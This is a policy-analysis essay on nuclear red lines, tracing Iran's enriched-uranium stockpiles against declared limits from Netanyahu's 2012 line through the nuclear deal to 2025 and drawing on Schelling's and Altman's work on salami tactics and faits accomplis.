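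Much of the audience could not tell what Netanyahu's diagram showed. He put Iran 70 percent of the way to a bomb after the first stage, and the diagram had another mark at 90 percent. DW's *Israel draws Iranian red line* mistook these for enrichment levels and reported that Iran might reach 70 percent enrichment by the following summer. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for ‘Clear Red Line’ on Iran* read the 90 percent mark as progress toward a bomb, which fits the speech much better. That reading also made reasonable sense to someone who knew the physics, because Iran would have done about 71 percent of the separative work needed for a bomb at 5 percent enrichment and 90 percent at 20.

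The speech gave no figure in kilograms, but Hymans and Gratias (2013) report in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold* that Israeli officials later specified 240 kg of 20 percent enriched uranium, which would put Iran one to two months from a significant quantity of weapons-grade material. The Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications* gave a similar range, 220 to 250 kg, and compared it with Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride gas.

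About a third of that gas by weight is fluorine, so 240 kg of it contains about 162 kg of uranium. With tails at 0.3 percent, one significant quantity takes about 126 kg of uranium, or 187 kg of gas. The 240 kg figure applies to an operator in a hurry, who discards tails at about 5 percent. Other analysts thought both figures were far too high. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy, estimated that a moderately skilled program needed 4 to 9 kg of uranium-235 for a bomb and that Iran already had about 11 kg in its 20 percent gas, which would mean Iran had crossed Netanyahu's line before he drew it.

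### Staying under 240 kilograms

Iran kept producing 40 to 50 kg of 20 percent gas a quarter, and by the end of 2012 it had almost certainly produced more than 240 kg in total. But it never held 240 kg as gas, because it turned a growing part of the gas into uranium oxide, a solid used in reactor fuel. The figures below come from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Those for February 2013 are calculated from the changes reported in May.

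| IAEA report | 20 percent gas produced so far | Still held as gas | Centrifuges installed in the main Natanz plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg | 9,400 |
| November 2012 | 233 kg | 135 kg | 10,400 |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg | 12,800 |
| May 2013 | 324 kg | 182 kg | 14,200 |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | 186 kg | 16,400 |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | 196 kg | 16,400 |

The 2012 stock figures leave out gas in cylinders already attached to the conversion line, but the 2013 figures include it, so the stock grew somewhat less over that first winter than the table suggests. The centrifuge counts for February and May 2013 include some empty casings.

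The timing of the conversion is the best evidence that Iran was paying attention to the line. Nothing changed immediately, and in the first report after the speech, a UN Security Council note of the same title dated 19 November, the stock in storage had risen by as much as Iran had produced. Iran then fed about 58 kg of gas into conversion between late September 2012 and May 2013, according to figures in the IAEA's May and August reports. Over the next three months it fed in another 44 kg and produced 48.5 kg of new gas, and its stock grew by less than 4 kg.

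Iran's restraint also has explanations other than Netanyahu's threat. Iran had begun the conversion in December 2011, nine months before the speech, and making reactor fuel requires oxide. It was also under heavy sanctions and about to elect a new president. Hassan Rouhani, who took office in the middle of 2013, wanted a settlement with the West. *Iran Putting Brakes on Nuclear Expansion Under Rouhani* (Dahl 2013), a Reuters report from that autumn, attributed the slowdown to him. The dates only partly support this. Iran stopped adding centrifuges after August 2013, when Rouhani was in office, but the stock had leveled off by the spring, before he took over. Netanyahu's threat is a likelier reason for the leveling off, though the need for fuel and a wish to keep talks alive could have had the same effect.

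Whatever its motive, Iran gave up little by converting some of its enriched gas to oxide. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that most of the oxide should still count as part of the stockpile because Iran could turn it back into centrifuge feed fairly easily. Uranium is harder to recover from fuel plates, but the 22 fuel assemblies that Iran had made by August 2013 contained less than 30 kg of the roughly 87 kg of uranium converted to oxide. The uranium in the remaining oxide, plus the 125 kg still in gas, exceeded the 162 kg in Netanyahu's line.

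Meanwhile the number of installed centrifuges rose quickly. Counting Fordow and the two production cascades in the pilot plant, Iran went from about 11,900 in August 2012 to about 19,500 a year later. If the new machines worked only as well as the old ones, the increase cut the time needed to make bomb material from any given stock by almost two-fifths. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that the additions put Iran on track for a "critical capability" despite its small stock. Iran was not using most of the added machines, but it could switch them on if it decided to break out. The Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran* counted about 10,200 centrifuges in operation, and Iran never fed the 1,008 more advanced machines at Natanz that year. It also kept the number making 20 percent uranium at Fordow fixed at 696.

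The line did not cover low-enriched uranium. By August 2013 Iran had almost 6,800 kg of gas enriched up to 5 percent, enough for five or six significant quantities if enriched further.

So Israel probably did deter Iran from accumulating 240 kg of one material in one chemical form. But Iran evaded the purpose of the line, which was to keep it from getting much closer to a bomb. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute had predicted this two weeks after the speech, in *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012). He pointed out that Iran could set the pace of the confrontation by adding centrifuges to increase its stock or sending gas for conversion to reduce it. Iran could also enrich small batches to 60 percent without ever collecting a bomb's worth at 20 percent, or stockpile low-enriched uranium while it perfected better centrifuges.

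### A weapon or the capability to make one

Obama refused to adopt Netanyahu's line and kept to his older position that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, before it had a nuclear weapons capability. Mitt Romney, Obama's Republican opponent that year, used the same phrase, and 74 senators supported that position in a letter to Obama in December.

The political scientists Hymans and Gratias trace the disagreement to an unstated premise about testing. If Iran could build bombs without testing one, a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium would be almost as good as a bomb, because outsiders might see nothing after that point. If Iran would test first, everyone could recognize the test, since sensors around the world now make a secret one practically impossible. The dispute over amounts of uranium was therefore partly about whether Iran would arm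 itself "silently or with a bang".

They expected a state that built nuclear weapons to test one. Of the ten states that have had nuclear weapons, they argue, only Israel almost certainly deployed them without a test. Japan has separated enough material for thousands of bombs but has built none. In the early 1990s American officials judged from North Korea's estimated plutonium stock that it had one or two weapons, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled.

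Pakistan is the most useful of these cases because American officials in 1985 had reason to think Pakistan could trust an untested design, but its scientists were less sure. Samar Mubarakmand, a leading physicist in the program, later said his country needed the 1998 tests to validate its design. Former president Pervez Musharraf said Pakistan had no operational weapons until about a year after those tests.

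Could Iran have copied Israel? Hymans and Gratias think it unlikely, since Israel's secrecy rested on four conditions that Iran lacked:

- a public and a political class uneasy about the bomb, with state institutions strong enough to keep officials quiet
- an American government willing to tolerate the arsenal if Israel did not announce it
- no nuclear-armed rival in the region that Israel had to deter openly
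- scientists good enough to do without a test, with French help and reportedly French test data

Iran's politicians, by contrast, boasted about the nuclear program and fought over it, and its military habitually tested new missiles before deploying them. This is decent evidence of Iran's habits, but weaker evidence of what Iran would do if it expected a test to provoke American airstrikes.

The argument also leaves out part of Netanyahu's case. He asked at what stage other countries could no longer stop Iran. He did not treat a significant quantity as a finished bomb, since he assumed Iran might need up to a year to make the detonator. Robert Gates, the former defense secretary, had a similar worry about a state that goes to the threshold and stops, asking "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" A test shows whether a state has a working device, but by then the state may have hidden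 the rest of its uranium. Lebovic considers this the most compelling objection to using a test as the limit. Iran could stockpile and disperse its material before testing one device, leaving an attacker with many more targets.

Israel also had less time to act than the United States. It lacked the American air force's refueling capacity and heavy bombs for buried targets, so Iran could put its plants beyond Israel's reach while they were still within America's. Two governments could agree on whether Iran would test and still want red lines in different places, because each needs a line that comes before its own last chance to act. Lebovic adds that Israel eventually deferred to the United States on the timing of any attack.

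### Lines, credibility and goals

Netanyahu told the General Assembly that "red lines don't lead to war; red lines prevent war", and cited NATO's founding treaty and the Cuban missile crisis. Singh agreed that red lines serve diplomacy. A state that knows where the line is can avoid crossing it, and the other side can negotiate without fearing that the talks are cover for a rush to build a bomb. The events of 2013 are at least compatible with this argument. Iran stayed under 240 kg, Israel did not attack, and in November the six powers and Iran reached an interim agreement.

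But Singh did not trust any single red line, so he wanted several, covering the uranium stockpile, the enrichment level, inspectors' access, the growth in centrifuges and any secret sites. He was willing to keep some of them private. He worried especially about small reductions in access, because each would look modest to a casual observer and the United States would find it hard to rally other countries against it.

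The Israeli analyst Ephraim Asculai opposed drawing red lines at all in *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran*, published in The American Interest. He argued that the United States, Israel and other states had kept moving their lines, and that every move damaged their credibility. His criticism was fair for 2012, when the Security Council's resolutions still required Iran to stop enriching but Netanyahu's new line implied that Iran could hold 239 kg of 20 percent uranium without being attacked. However, the demand for zero enrichment had been ineffective for six years, and repeating it would not have made clear to Iran which further step might start a war.

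Lebovic explains that Obama preferred to stay vague because a precise line shows the other side how close it can safely come, and may force the government that drew it to act mainly to save face. Obama faced such pressure over Syria. In August 2012 he warned its government against using chemical weapons, without saying how much use, or how much proof, would bring a response. He later conceded that Syria might have used them, but he did not respond forcefully, and critics said that he had damaged American credibility well beyond Syria. The vagueness of his warning evidently did not protect him from this criticism.

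Lebovic's broader criticism, that measurable indicators distract from a state's goals, also applies to this dispute. Japan and South Korea have more developed nuclear industries than Iran, yet nobody draws red lines for them. Officials who think Iran has little use for a bomb favor limits that are vague or far from its current capabilities, while those who think it would use one to attack or coerce its neighbors want a limit closer to those capabilities. Each group then chooses a technical measure that fits the limit it wants. Lebovic also doubts that the 20 percent stockpile deserved so much attention, since more centrifuges making low-enriched uranium could eventually supply a large arsenal.

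This is a convincing account of the quarrel between Washington and Jerusalem. But even a government that judges Iran's current goals correctly must decide how much enriched uranium it can accept Iran having if those goals change, as Lebovic concedes they can.

### From one line to a bundle

Netanyahu's threat may have kept Iran's stock of 20 percent gas below 240 kg, but Iran eliminated that stock only under the interim agreement, which took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent, stopped installing centrifuges and let inspectors into its plants daily, in return for limited relief from sanctions. The IAEA (2014) reported in February that Iran had 161 kg of 20 percent gas left and was diluting some of it and converting the rest. By November none remained as gas, according to Iran Watch (2014).

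The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. It abandoned the demand that Iran stop enriching and set a group of limits in its place. Lebovic describes the main ones:

- Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years.
- It would keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium for 15 years, down from about 10,000 kg.
- It would cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000 and enrich with only about 5,000 of them, all of the oldest type, for 10 years.
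- It would enrich only at Natanz for 15 years and keep nuclear material out of Fordow.
- It would rebuild its unfinished reactor at Arak to make less plutonium, and would not separate plutonium from spent fuel.
- Inspectors would follow the uranium from the mine onward, monitor the making and storage of centrifuges, and could ask to visit suspect sites.

In exchange, Iran would regain an estimated $100 billion in frozen oil revenue and get relief from most international sanctions over its nuclear program. Netanyahu's red line had included no such benefits, only the threat of bombing if Iran crossed it.

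The negotiators chose the limits as a set to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. The enrichment formula shows how the limits depend on each other. The 300 kg limit refers to hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium, a little over a quarter of the 3.67 percent material needed to produce a significant quantity. Iran would have to make up the rest from natural uranium. With tails at 0.3 percent, the whole process takes about 4,400 SWU, or a year's output from 5,000 centrifuges if each provides about 0.9 SWU a year. Relaxing one limit at a time, with the same output per centrifuge, gives these results.

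| Limits in force | Approximate time to one significant quantity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 12 months |
| All except the cap on low-enriched uranium | 5 months |
| All except the cap on centrifuges (19,000 running) | 3 months |
| All except the ban on 20 percent uranium (one bomb's worth in stock) | 6 weeks |

These rough figures leave out the time for re-piping cascades, but they show why the 3.67 percent limit could not have worked alone. Iran could have obeyed it with 19,000 centrifuges and tons of low-enriched uranium, and still have needed only a month or two. The deal restricted the type of centrifuge as well as the number because one machine with five times the output could replace five.

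Because the deal bundled its limits together, Iran could no longer make up for restraint in one area by expanding in another, as it had in 2013. The inspections also worked together. A secret enrichment plant would have required uranium, centrifuges and trained people, and inspectors were now monitoring the mines and centrifuge workshops as well as the plants. Lebovic notes that a system of imperfect checks could still deter Iran, provided it feared even a modest chance of being caught.

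The agreement also specified a penalty, which Reagan's letter to Zia had not. Any party could bring a complaint to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return within weeks unless the Council agreed to keep them lifted. This made punishment easier to start but no easier to fit to a small offense. Critics expected Iran to cheat a little at a time, and expected officials who remembered the years of bargaining to find reasons to let it pass. Experts would argue over whether the evidence was good enough, or whether a few extra kilograms brought Iran meaningfully closer to a bomb. Iran could also threaten to drop every limit if the sanctions came back.

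The deal left Iran's engineers with the knowledge of how to enrich uranium. Iran could also contest a request to visit a suspect site and delay access for weeks, perhaps long enough to remove evidence of work on a detonator. The usefulness of a year's warning depended on how governments responded. Lebovic points out that the United States did not need a year to move forces into position against known sites, while new sanctions would take considerably longer than a year to work. He suspects that Washington's request for a year revealed doubts about its own willingness to act.

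The deal's expiry dates caused the fiercest argument. Supporters hoped that 15 years of trade and cooperation would change Iran, and stressed how hard it would be to cheat in the meantime. Critics said Iran would wait for the limits to expire. Lebovic finds both sides inconsistent. The critics described an Iran so eager for a bomb that it would cheat at once, yet patient enough to hold off for 15 years. The supporters thought Iran dangerous enough to need extraordinary limits now, but could not say why it would be safe to lift them later.

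The effect of the deal's expiring limits on breakout time was not in dispute. Breakout time would start to fall once Iran could introduce better centrifuges, on a schedule that began after eight and a half years. When the last caps on enrichment ended, Iran could legally build a plant large enough to fuel power reactors, which would cut breakout time to days. None of those dates had arrived when the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018.

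## How step-by-step progress defeats declared limits

Pakistan passed one declared limit and Iran worked its way around another, without either taking a single step that a rival government thought worth a war. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of advance in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, 18 years before Reagan wrote to Zia. In his example, a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If they allow that, he stands up, with no more of him in the water than before, and then begins to wade. Before long the parents are asking only that he stay where they can see him.

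Schelling called this salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the name to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi. In the late 1940s, Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut away larger and larger parts of their own party, "like slices of salami".

### Commitments and their thresholds

Salami tactics work because every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. Schelling adds that nobody knows exactly where this threshold lies, so a rival can probe for it. If the other side objects, the rival calls the trespass an accident. If not, the rival carries on, and the trespass becomes a precedent that raises the threshold. Where small and large violations differ only in degree, as enrichment levels do, the rival can start with something too minor to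 provoke a response and increase it "by imperceptible degrees".

The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin in small steps. After clashes on the border, Moscow sends a division to keep order. Soviet forces then close the road to the city, and when the city runs short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them. At each step, the Western allies have to ask whether this is the invasion they promised to resist.

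Schelling thought that words alone rarely made such a promise believable. A government had to put itself in a position where it could not back out. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Red Army, but their deaths would have forced Washington into the war. West Berlin was also too small for its garrison to overlook even a minor encroachment. The allies' commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer. When East Germany put up the Wall in 1961, the allies interpreted their obligations leniently, as the Soviets had probably expected.

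A state that moves from 5 to 6 percent enrichment crosses no border where another government could station troops as a tripwire. IAEA inspectors are the nearest equivalent, since expelling them is a sudden and public act, but no treaty obliges any government to go to war over it.

Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, his term for making a rival do something. To deter, a government can declare its limit and wait. To compel, it usually has to act first, set a deadline and say how much compliance is enough. "Go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far. Schelling observed that a threat to make a rival stop something already under way has some of the same difficulties. So if a government tolerates the first centrifuges and later wants them shut down, it has to start a confrontation that it could once have left the other side to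 start.

### Four gaps in a red line

Dan Altman's work on the fait accompli offers the most systematic answer to the question of which red lines invite this treatment. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) defines a fait accompli as imposing a limited gain without permission and hoping that the adversary will relent. Altman compares it to a thief who, instead of demanding a wallet at gunpoint, grabs it and bets that the owner will not attack to get it back. Of the 36 island seizures he counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war.

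Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that states had taken territory by fait accompli far more often than they had extracted it by threats. Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his latest book, reports that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small, targeted seizures have persisted.

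Altman sorts the gaps in red lines into four kinds, each of which has a counterpart in nuclear diplomacy:

- An arbitrary line has nothing to set it apart from the points on either side. Reagan's 5 percent limit for Pakistan could as easily have been 4 or 6.
- An imprecise line leaves room to argue about what counts as crossing it. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote President Biden's envoy warning of a response if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort".
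- An incomplete line leaves open another way to the same gain. Netanyahu's 2012 line covered a stock of 20 percent gas and left Iran free to add centrifuges.
- An unverifiable line is one that a state can cross in secret, or cross and deny.

Altman and Miller (2017), in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation*, treat these weaknesses as matters of degree. They also distinguish imprecision from secrecy, since a government can announce a vague line publicly or convey an exact one privately, as Reagan did. They caution against blaming every violation on a gap in the line. With the war in Afghanistan going on, Zia might have broken a limit with no gaps just as safely.

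Altman and Miller find only a handful of cases since 1918 in which a state repeatedly took land from a neighbor in peacetime, including Germany in the 1930s, the India-China border around 1960, and the Spratly Islands. Most land grabs were not part of a series, so one does not always lead to another. Enrichment may be different, because a state has to send troops again for each new piece of land, whereas a centrifuge plant keeps producing until somebody stops it. Pakistan and Iran fit that idea, but two countries are too few to establish how often one step in enrichment leads to the next.

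### Early lines and late lines

A government trying to stop a nuclear program can draw a red line at almost any stage, from the first enrichment plant to the first test. Altman and Miller complain that scholars had said almost nothing about how to choose the stage. They ask which weaknesses in each line the state pursuing the program could exploit to advance it while limiting the punishment.

A ban on testing is the most clearly defined limit. The line between no explosions and one is not arbitrary, and a secret test is hardly possible. But the ban leaves a large gap, because a state can build an arsenal without a confirmed test, as Israel did. A test is also a poor measure of how dangerous a state has become. India exploded a device in 1974, called it peaceful, and needed well over a decade more to build weapons it could deliver.

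A ban on possessing a weapon comes closer to what other governments fear, but they have trouble agreeing on what counts as a weapon. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, during talks on selling F-4 fighters to Israel, American officials asked what the word meant. Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon had not been introduced if nobody had tested or announced it. The Americans thought that having one counted as introducing it. A state can also keep the parts of a bomb in separate rooms and say truthfully that it has not assembled one.

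Some governments would rather forbid the effort to build a bomb, which begins years earlier. This line depends on a state's intentions, which even historians disagree about in hindsight. Altman and Miller compare two standard lists of past weapons programs. One classifies Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan as having only explored the idea, while the other classifies them as having pursued a bomb. For Yugoslavia, the classifications are reversed. Intelligence agencies have to judge such cases as they happen. American agencies underestimated Iraq's program before the 1991 war, and in 2003 they were confident that Iraq had revived a program it had abandoned.

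Limits on enrichment levels and stockpiles are easier to check where inspectors have access. They are also more arbitrary than a ban on weapons or tests and, as Iran showed in 2013, less complete than they look. Even a precise, well-monitored limit may go unenforced if the available punishment is far larger than the offense. In November 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had slightly exceeded the nuclear deal's cap on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, for the second time that year, but nobody restored UN sanctions over it.

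The earliest practical line forbids enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel. Zero plants is a natural limit, and a state without any is a long way from a bomb. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up reprocessing, and both did. France dropped the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but West Germany insisted on going ahead with nuclear exports to Brazil. In 1995 Russia gave up a plan to sell centrifuges to Iran after the United States objected.

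This record is better than that of the later lines, but that is probably due in part to American leverage, since South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defense. An early line also has gaps. Altman and Miller warn that a government watching only reactors and reprocessing leaves the enrichment route open, and Pakistan took that route. States can also hide reactors, not just small centrifuge plants. Syria disguised a reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel bombed in 2007.

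Drawing the line early gives other governments more time to respond, but the first violation looks trivial. A pilot plant with a few dozen centrifuges may well be for reactor fuel, and few publics would support a war over it. Once a state is assembling a bomb, the case for force is much easier to make, but other governments may have only days to act, and the material may have been moved. Of the two American and Israeli positions that Hymans and Gratias compared, prohibiting the capability to make a weapon draws the line earlier than prohibiting the weapon itself.

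Once a state has passed an early line, its opponents can still demand that it halt where it is. The current level has an advantage over any other number because nobody has to invent it. Altman and Miller point out that a government can accept a halt for now and keep seeking a rollback, as the six powers did with Iran in 2013. The drawback is that the state being asked to halt chose the level.

### Ten steps and one war

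A government might tolerate every step of an advance that it would have fought to prevent as a whole. Suppose a challenger can advance in ten steps, each of which reduces the defender's security by 2 units. A war would reduce it by 12 units and prevent the current step and all later ones, but would not undo earlier ones. A defender that judges each step separately compares 2 with 12 and never fights. After ten steps it has lost 20 units, 8 more than it would have lost by going to war at the start.

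A defender that looks ahead compares the war with everything still to come.

| Step about to be taken | Loss from this step alone | Loss if all remaining steps follow | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

At any of the first four steps, the defender loses less by going to war than by giving up everything that remains. At the fifth step the losses are equal, and from the sixth on, the defender loses more by going to war. If it is certain that the challenger will take every step, it should fight immediately, because each step of delay adds 2 to its losses.

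A challenger that does the same calculation sees that the fourth step is the last one the defender would fight over, so it takes three steps and stops. The defender expects this and lets those three pass, losing 6. When both sides look ahead, the fourth step works as a red line even if nobody has declared it. But this limit depends on each side knowing what the other stands to lose. If the challenger believes that the defender would lose 21 in a war, when the true figure is 12, it expects no resistance at any point, takes the fourth step and ends up at war.

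Moving the losses toward the end gives the defender more time. Suppose it loses 0.5 at each of the first eight steps and 8 at each of the last two, for the same total of 20. A defender that considers one step at a time still never fights, since 8 is less than the 12 it would lose by fighting. One that looks ahead can allow eight steps, lose only 4, and still have 16 at stake at the ninth. This is probably closer to how most governments see a nuclear program, in which a pilot plant does them little harm and a bomb does a great deal. But waiting is dangerous in enrichment because the last steps are the quickest, and a defender waiting for the ninth step may learn of it after the tenth.

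So far the defender has known what the challenger intends. Suppose instead that each unopposed step leads to another with probability p. If the defender never resists, its expected loss from the first step onward is

2(1 + p + p² + … + p⁹)

The defender's expected loss from not going to war is about 4 if p, the chance that each step is followed by another, is 0.5, and about 9 if p is 0.8. It reaches 12, the loss from war, only when p is about 0.88. By the fourth step, fewer steps remain to prevent, so p would have to be about 0.95 for the two losses to be equal. Two governments that agree on every technical fact can still disagree about war because they estimate p differently.

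Yielding may itself change p. If an easy success persuades a cautious challenger to continue, so that p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected loss rises from about 4 to about 13, and resisting the first step becomes worth fighting a war. A challenger therefore has good reason to make each step look like the final one. According to Maass, salami tactics are more attractive when, among other conditions, the expanding state can calm fears about what it will take next. When Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, it could point to a research reactor as the reason.

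### When a gradual advance can be stopped

If a rival seizes its whole objective at once, deterrence has failed for good, but if the advance takes months or years, Schelling notes, the defender can still show partway through that the threat was real. In practice, it is hard to find a response that makes sense over a step that gains the rival so little.

One way to defend a limit is to make backing down more damaging. In the example, the defender will fight over a single step if yielding would lose it more than 10 in other disputes. Schelling thought American commitments depended on each other in this way. If the United States let the Soviets have California and then fought them over Texas, he joked, they "could sue for breach of promise", because it had in effect told them they could have Texas too. A government can deliberately stake its reputation by making a public threat, but he warned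 that doing so for every small place would "cheapen the currency". Although Altman and Powers (2022) do not think governments should abandon redlines altogether, they point out in *When Redlines Fail* that the adversary may also ignore the threat. The defender then has to choose between humiliation and a war over something worth 2.

Responses smaller than war avoid this choice. Suppose the challenger gains 3 from each step, and sanctions would make the challenger lose 4 and the defender lose 1. The defender then loses 1 to avoid losing 2, which is sensible at every step, even the tenth. But if the challenger takes all ten steps despite the sanctions, the defender loses 30 instead of the 20 it would have lost by doing nothing. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman cut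 off their supplies until they left. Schelling uses the case to show that slow pressure can get around a commitment to fight. The pressure worked because the French army depended completely on American supplies.

The defender can also let the risk of war grow without deciding to start one. Schelling described the Western threat over Berlin as a promise to begin "a process that may quickly get out of hand". Suppose the first step carries a 5 percent chance of war, the second 10 percent, the third 15 percent and so on, and that the challenger would lose 24 in a war. The expected loss from the second step is then 2.4, less than the 3 the challenger gains. The expected loss from the third is 3.6, so the challenger stops after two. Those two steps together carry a one in seven chance of war, which would harm the defender too.

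A reputation for unpredictability works similarly. Schelling thinks a government that cannot defend every detail of a vague commitment may do well to be "occasionally unreasonable", so that rivals are less sure which loopholes they can safely use. Altman prefers tripwires such as the Berlin garrison and calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". He concedes, however, that placing a tripwire can provoke the other side.

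All of these methods work better if one step stands out, because both sides can then see where resistance is likely to begin. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba gradually and for a long time met no forceful response. Nuclear missiles were a conspicuous addition, and in October 1962 President Kennedy treated them as intolerable. American warnings against putting weapons in Cuba had already failed, perhaps because Moscow found them unclear or did not believe them. As Schelling observed, the missiles could simply stay in place, so Kennedy had to make the next move. He ordered a naval quarantine and demanded their removal, which meant compelling the Soviets to undo a step that the United States had failed to deter.

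## From 3.67 to 60 percent, 2018 to early 2025

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the deal's limits for another year. Smetana (2025) explains in *How Iran Overplayed its Hand* that Iran was relying on the remaining parties to offset the American pressure. The Europeans tried to set up a special trade channel, but Washington threatened foreign companies with sanctions, and the channel brought Iran little relief.

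On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing parts of the deal, and that it would go further in 60 days unless the other parties protected it from the sanctions. The 60 days ran out on 7 July, and the next day inspectors confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium above 3.67 percent. The limit had held for three and a half years, as long as Iran received, or still hoped to receive, what the other parties had promised in exchange.

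### The steps and the reasons for them

The dates and quantities in this table come from IAEA reports.

| Date | Step | Occasion, or Iran's reason | Limits other governments had declared | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock passes the deal's cap | US sanctions | The cap, backed by a return of UN sanctions | US sanctions continue; UN sanctions stay lifted |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment to about 4.5 percent | US sanctions; reactor fuel | 3.67 percent, with the same penalty | The same |
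| 4 January 2021 | 20 percent at Fordow | Killing of a scientist; pressure to lift sanctions | 3.67 percent; Netanyahu's 2012 line on the 20 percent stock | President Biden tries to restore the deal |
| 17 April 2021 | 60 percent at Natanz | Explosion at Natanz | 3.67 percent; no nuclear weapon | US warnings in June and November |
| 22 January 2023 | Particles of up to 83.7 percent at Fordow | "Unintended fluctuations" | No weapon; nothing "too close for comfort" | More inspections; report in June of an Israeli line at 90 percent |
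| 5 December 2024 | Output at 60 percent rises to over 34 kg a month | Bargaining leverage, in Smetana's view | No weapon; 90 percent | Europeans threaten to restore UN sanctions |
| 17 May 2025 | Stock at 60 percent reaches 408.6 kg | Inspectors are watching it, so "no cause for concern" | The same | IAEA voices "serious concern" |

Iran began with very small breaches. On 1 July 2019 the IAEA (2019) found 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, 2.2 kg over the cap. A week later the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) gave Iran's own figure for its new enrichment level, about 4.5 percent. An adviser to Iran's supreme leader had suggested that the Bushehr power reactor needed 5 percent fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, other officials had already mentioned 20 percent,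 for which Iran had no practical need at the time.

The next two steps were much larger, and both followed attacks that Iran blamed on Israel. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist. Parliament responded with a law that called for 20 percent enrichment, among other measures, as *Iran tells IAEA it plans to enrich uranium to up to 20%* reported. On 31 December Iran told the IAEA it would comply with the law, and four days later the IAEA recorded the start of production in 1,044 old centrifuges at Fordow. Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, said on television that the change had taken 12 hours. *20% Uranium Enrichment Started in Fordow Facility* (2021), from the state news agency IRNA, reports that he described the move as part of a strategy to get sanctions lifted.

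The step to 60 percent came even faster. On 11 April 2021 an explosion damaged the plant at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would start enriching uranium to 60 percent (AFP, *Iran tells UN agency it will start enriching uranium to 60%*, 2021) and formally notified the IAEA (IAEA, 2021). By 17 April Iran was making uranium that it declared to be 55.3 percent enriched, and a sample it took on 20 April measured 59.6 percent, according to the IAEA.

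Iran notified the IAEA each time before it raised the enrichment level. Unlike the child in Schelling's example, Iran wanted its opponent to notice each step, because it wanted something in return. It restricted inspections for the same reason. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress* describes the cuts in inspectors' access from February 2021 as an effort to push Washington back into the deal. These were political decisions that Iran could have made sooner, later or not at all, and their dates follow sanctions, a killing and an explosion much more closely than any technical schedule.

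None of the other governments thought Iran's enrichment to 4.5 percent, or later to 20 percent, was worth a war. A state can retaliate openly for each harm done to it and still end up far beyond the limits its rivals had declared.

### How the stock grew

Iran's enrichment level rose in a few announced jumps, but its stock of 60 percent uranium grew more gradually. The IAEA counted about 62 kg in October 2022, 87.5 kg in February 2023 and 114.1 kg that May. A bomb's worth, taken as one significant quantity, is about 42 kg.

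Growth then almost stopped, with the stock rising by less than 8 kg in the nine months to February 2024. *Blocking the Breakout* (Noronha, 2024), a paper for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a hawkish Washington think tank, claims that Iran traded a limited, temporary reduction in enrichment for American sanctions waivers worth billions of dollars. The slowdown fits that claim. The stock reached 142.1 kg in May 2024.

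The largest increase came after December 2024, when Iran began feeding two cascades at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put their new output at more than 34 kg a month, up from about 5 kg a month in early 2023. Iran increased production nearly sevenfold without going to a new enrichment level, and with hardly any more machines in the two cascades, because other centrifuges had already enriched the feed to 20 percent.

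The stock at 60 percent then rose from 274.8 kg in February 2025 to 408.6 kg in May. Over the same three months, the stock at 20 percent fell from 607 to 275 kg, so Iran was largely enriching uranium it already held at 20 percent. At that pace it would have used up the 20 percent material by August. The increase was still serious, but anyone who looked only at the 60 percent figure would have overestimated how much closer Iran had come to a bomb since February, because most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done by 20 percent.

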